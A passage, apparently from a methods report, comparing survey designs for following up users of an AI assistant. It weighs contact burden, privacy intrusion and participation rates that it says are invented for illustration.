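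| External panel | about 10, plus 88 to people who don't use the assistant | Names, addresses and ratings, held by the survey organisation | 0.18 |

All the designs use dates set in advance, which requires no extra time or personal information from users. Asking each person on four dates instead of one would roughly quadruple the survey invitations and give the developer a history of each person's mood.

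Pursuit adds few contacts, but they are the most intrusive. Most of the extra messages in tracing only ask people to confirm an address. A developer could halve these requests by asking once during the six months instead of twice, but would probably lose touch with more people.

The external panel seems to do best, but its figure of 0.18 depends on participation rates that nobody can check. It also moves much of the burden to people with no connection to the product. In Pew's panel, about 31 in 1,000 people get through every stage. At that rate, finding 24,500 respondents would mean approaching roughly 790,000 people.

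The response rates in this comparison are invented, and different rates could change the ranking. For example, if few people left the product, pursuit would achieve more than tracing. A developer can estimate its own rates in a first round before deciding how much contact information to collect.

A developer doesn't have to use the most demanding design every time. If it combined pursuit and tracing before two major releases a year and used a plain random sample in the other two quarters, it would make about 100 contacts per 1,000 users a year and pursue or trace about 1,600 people out of a million.
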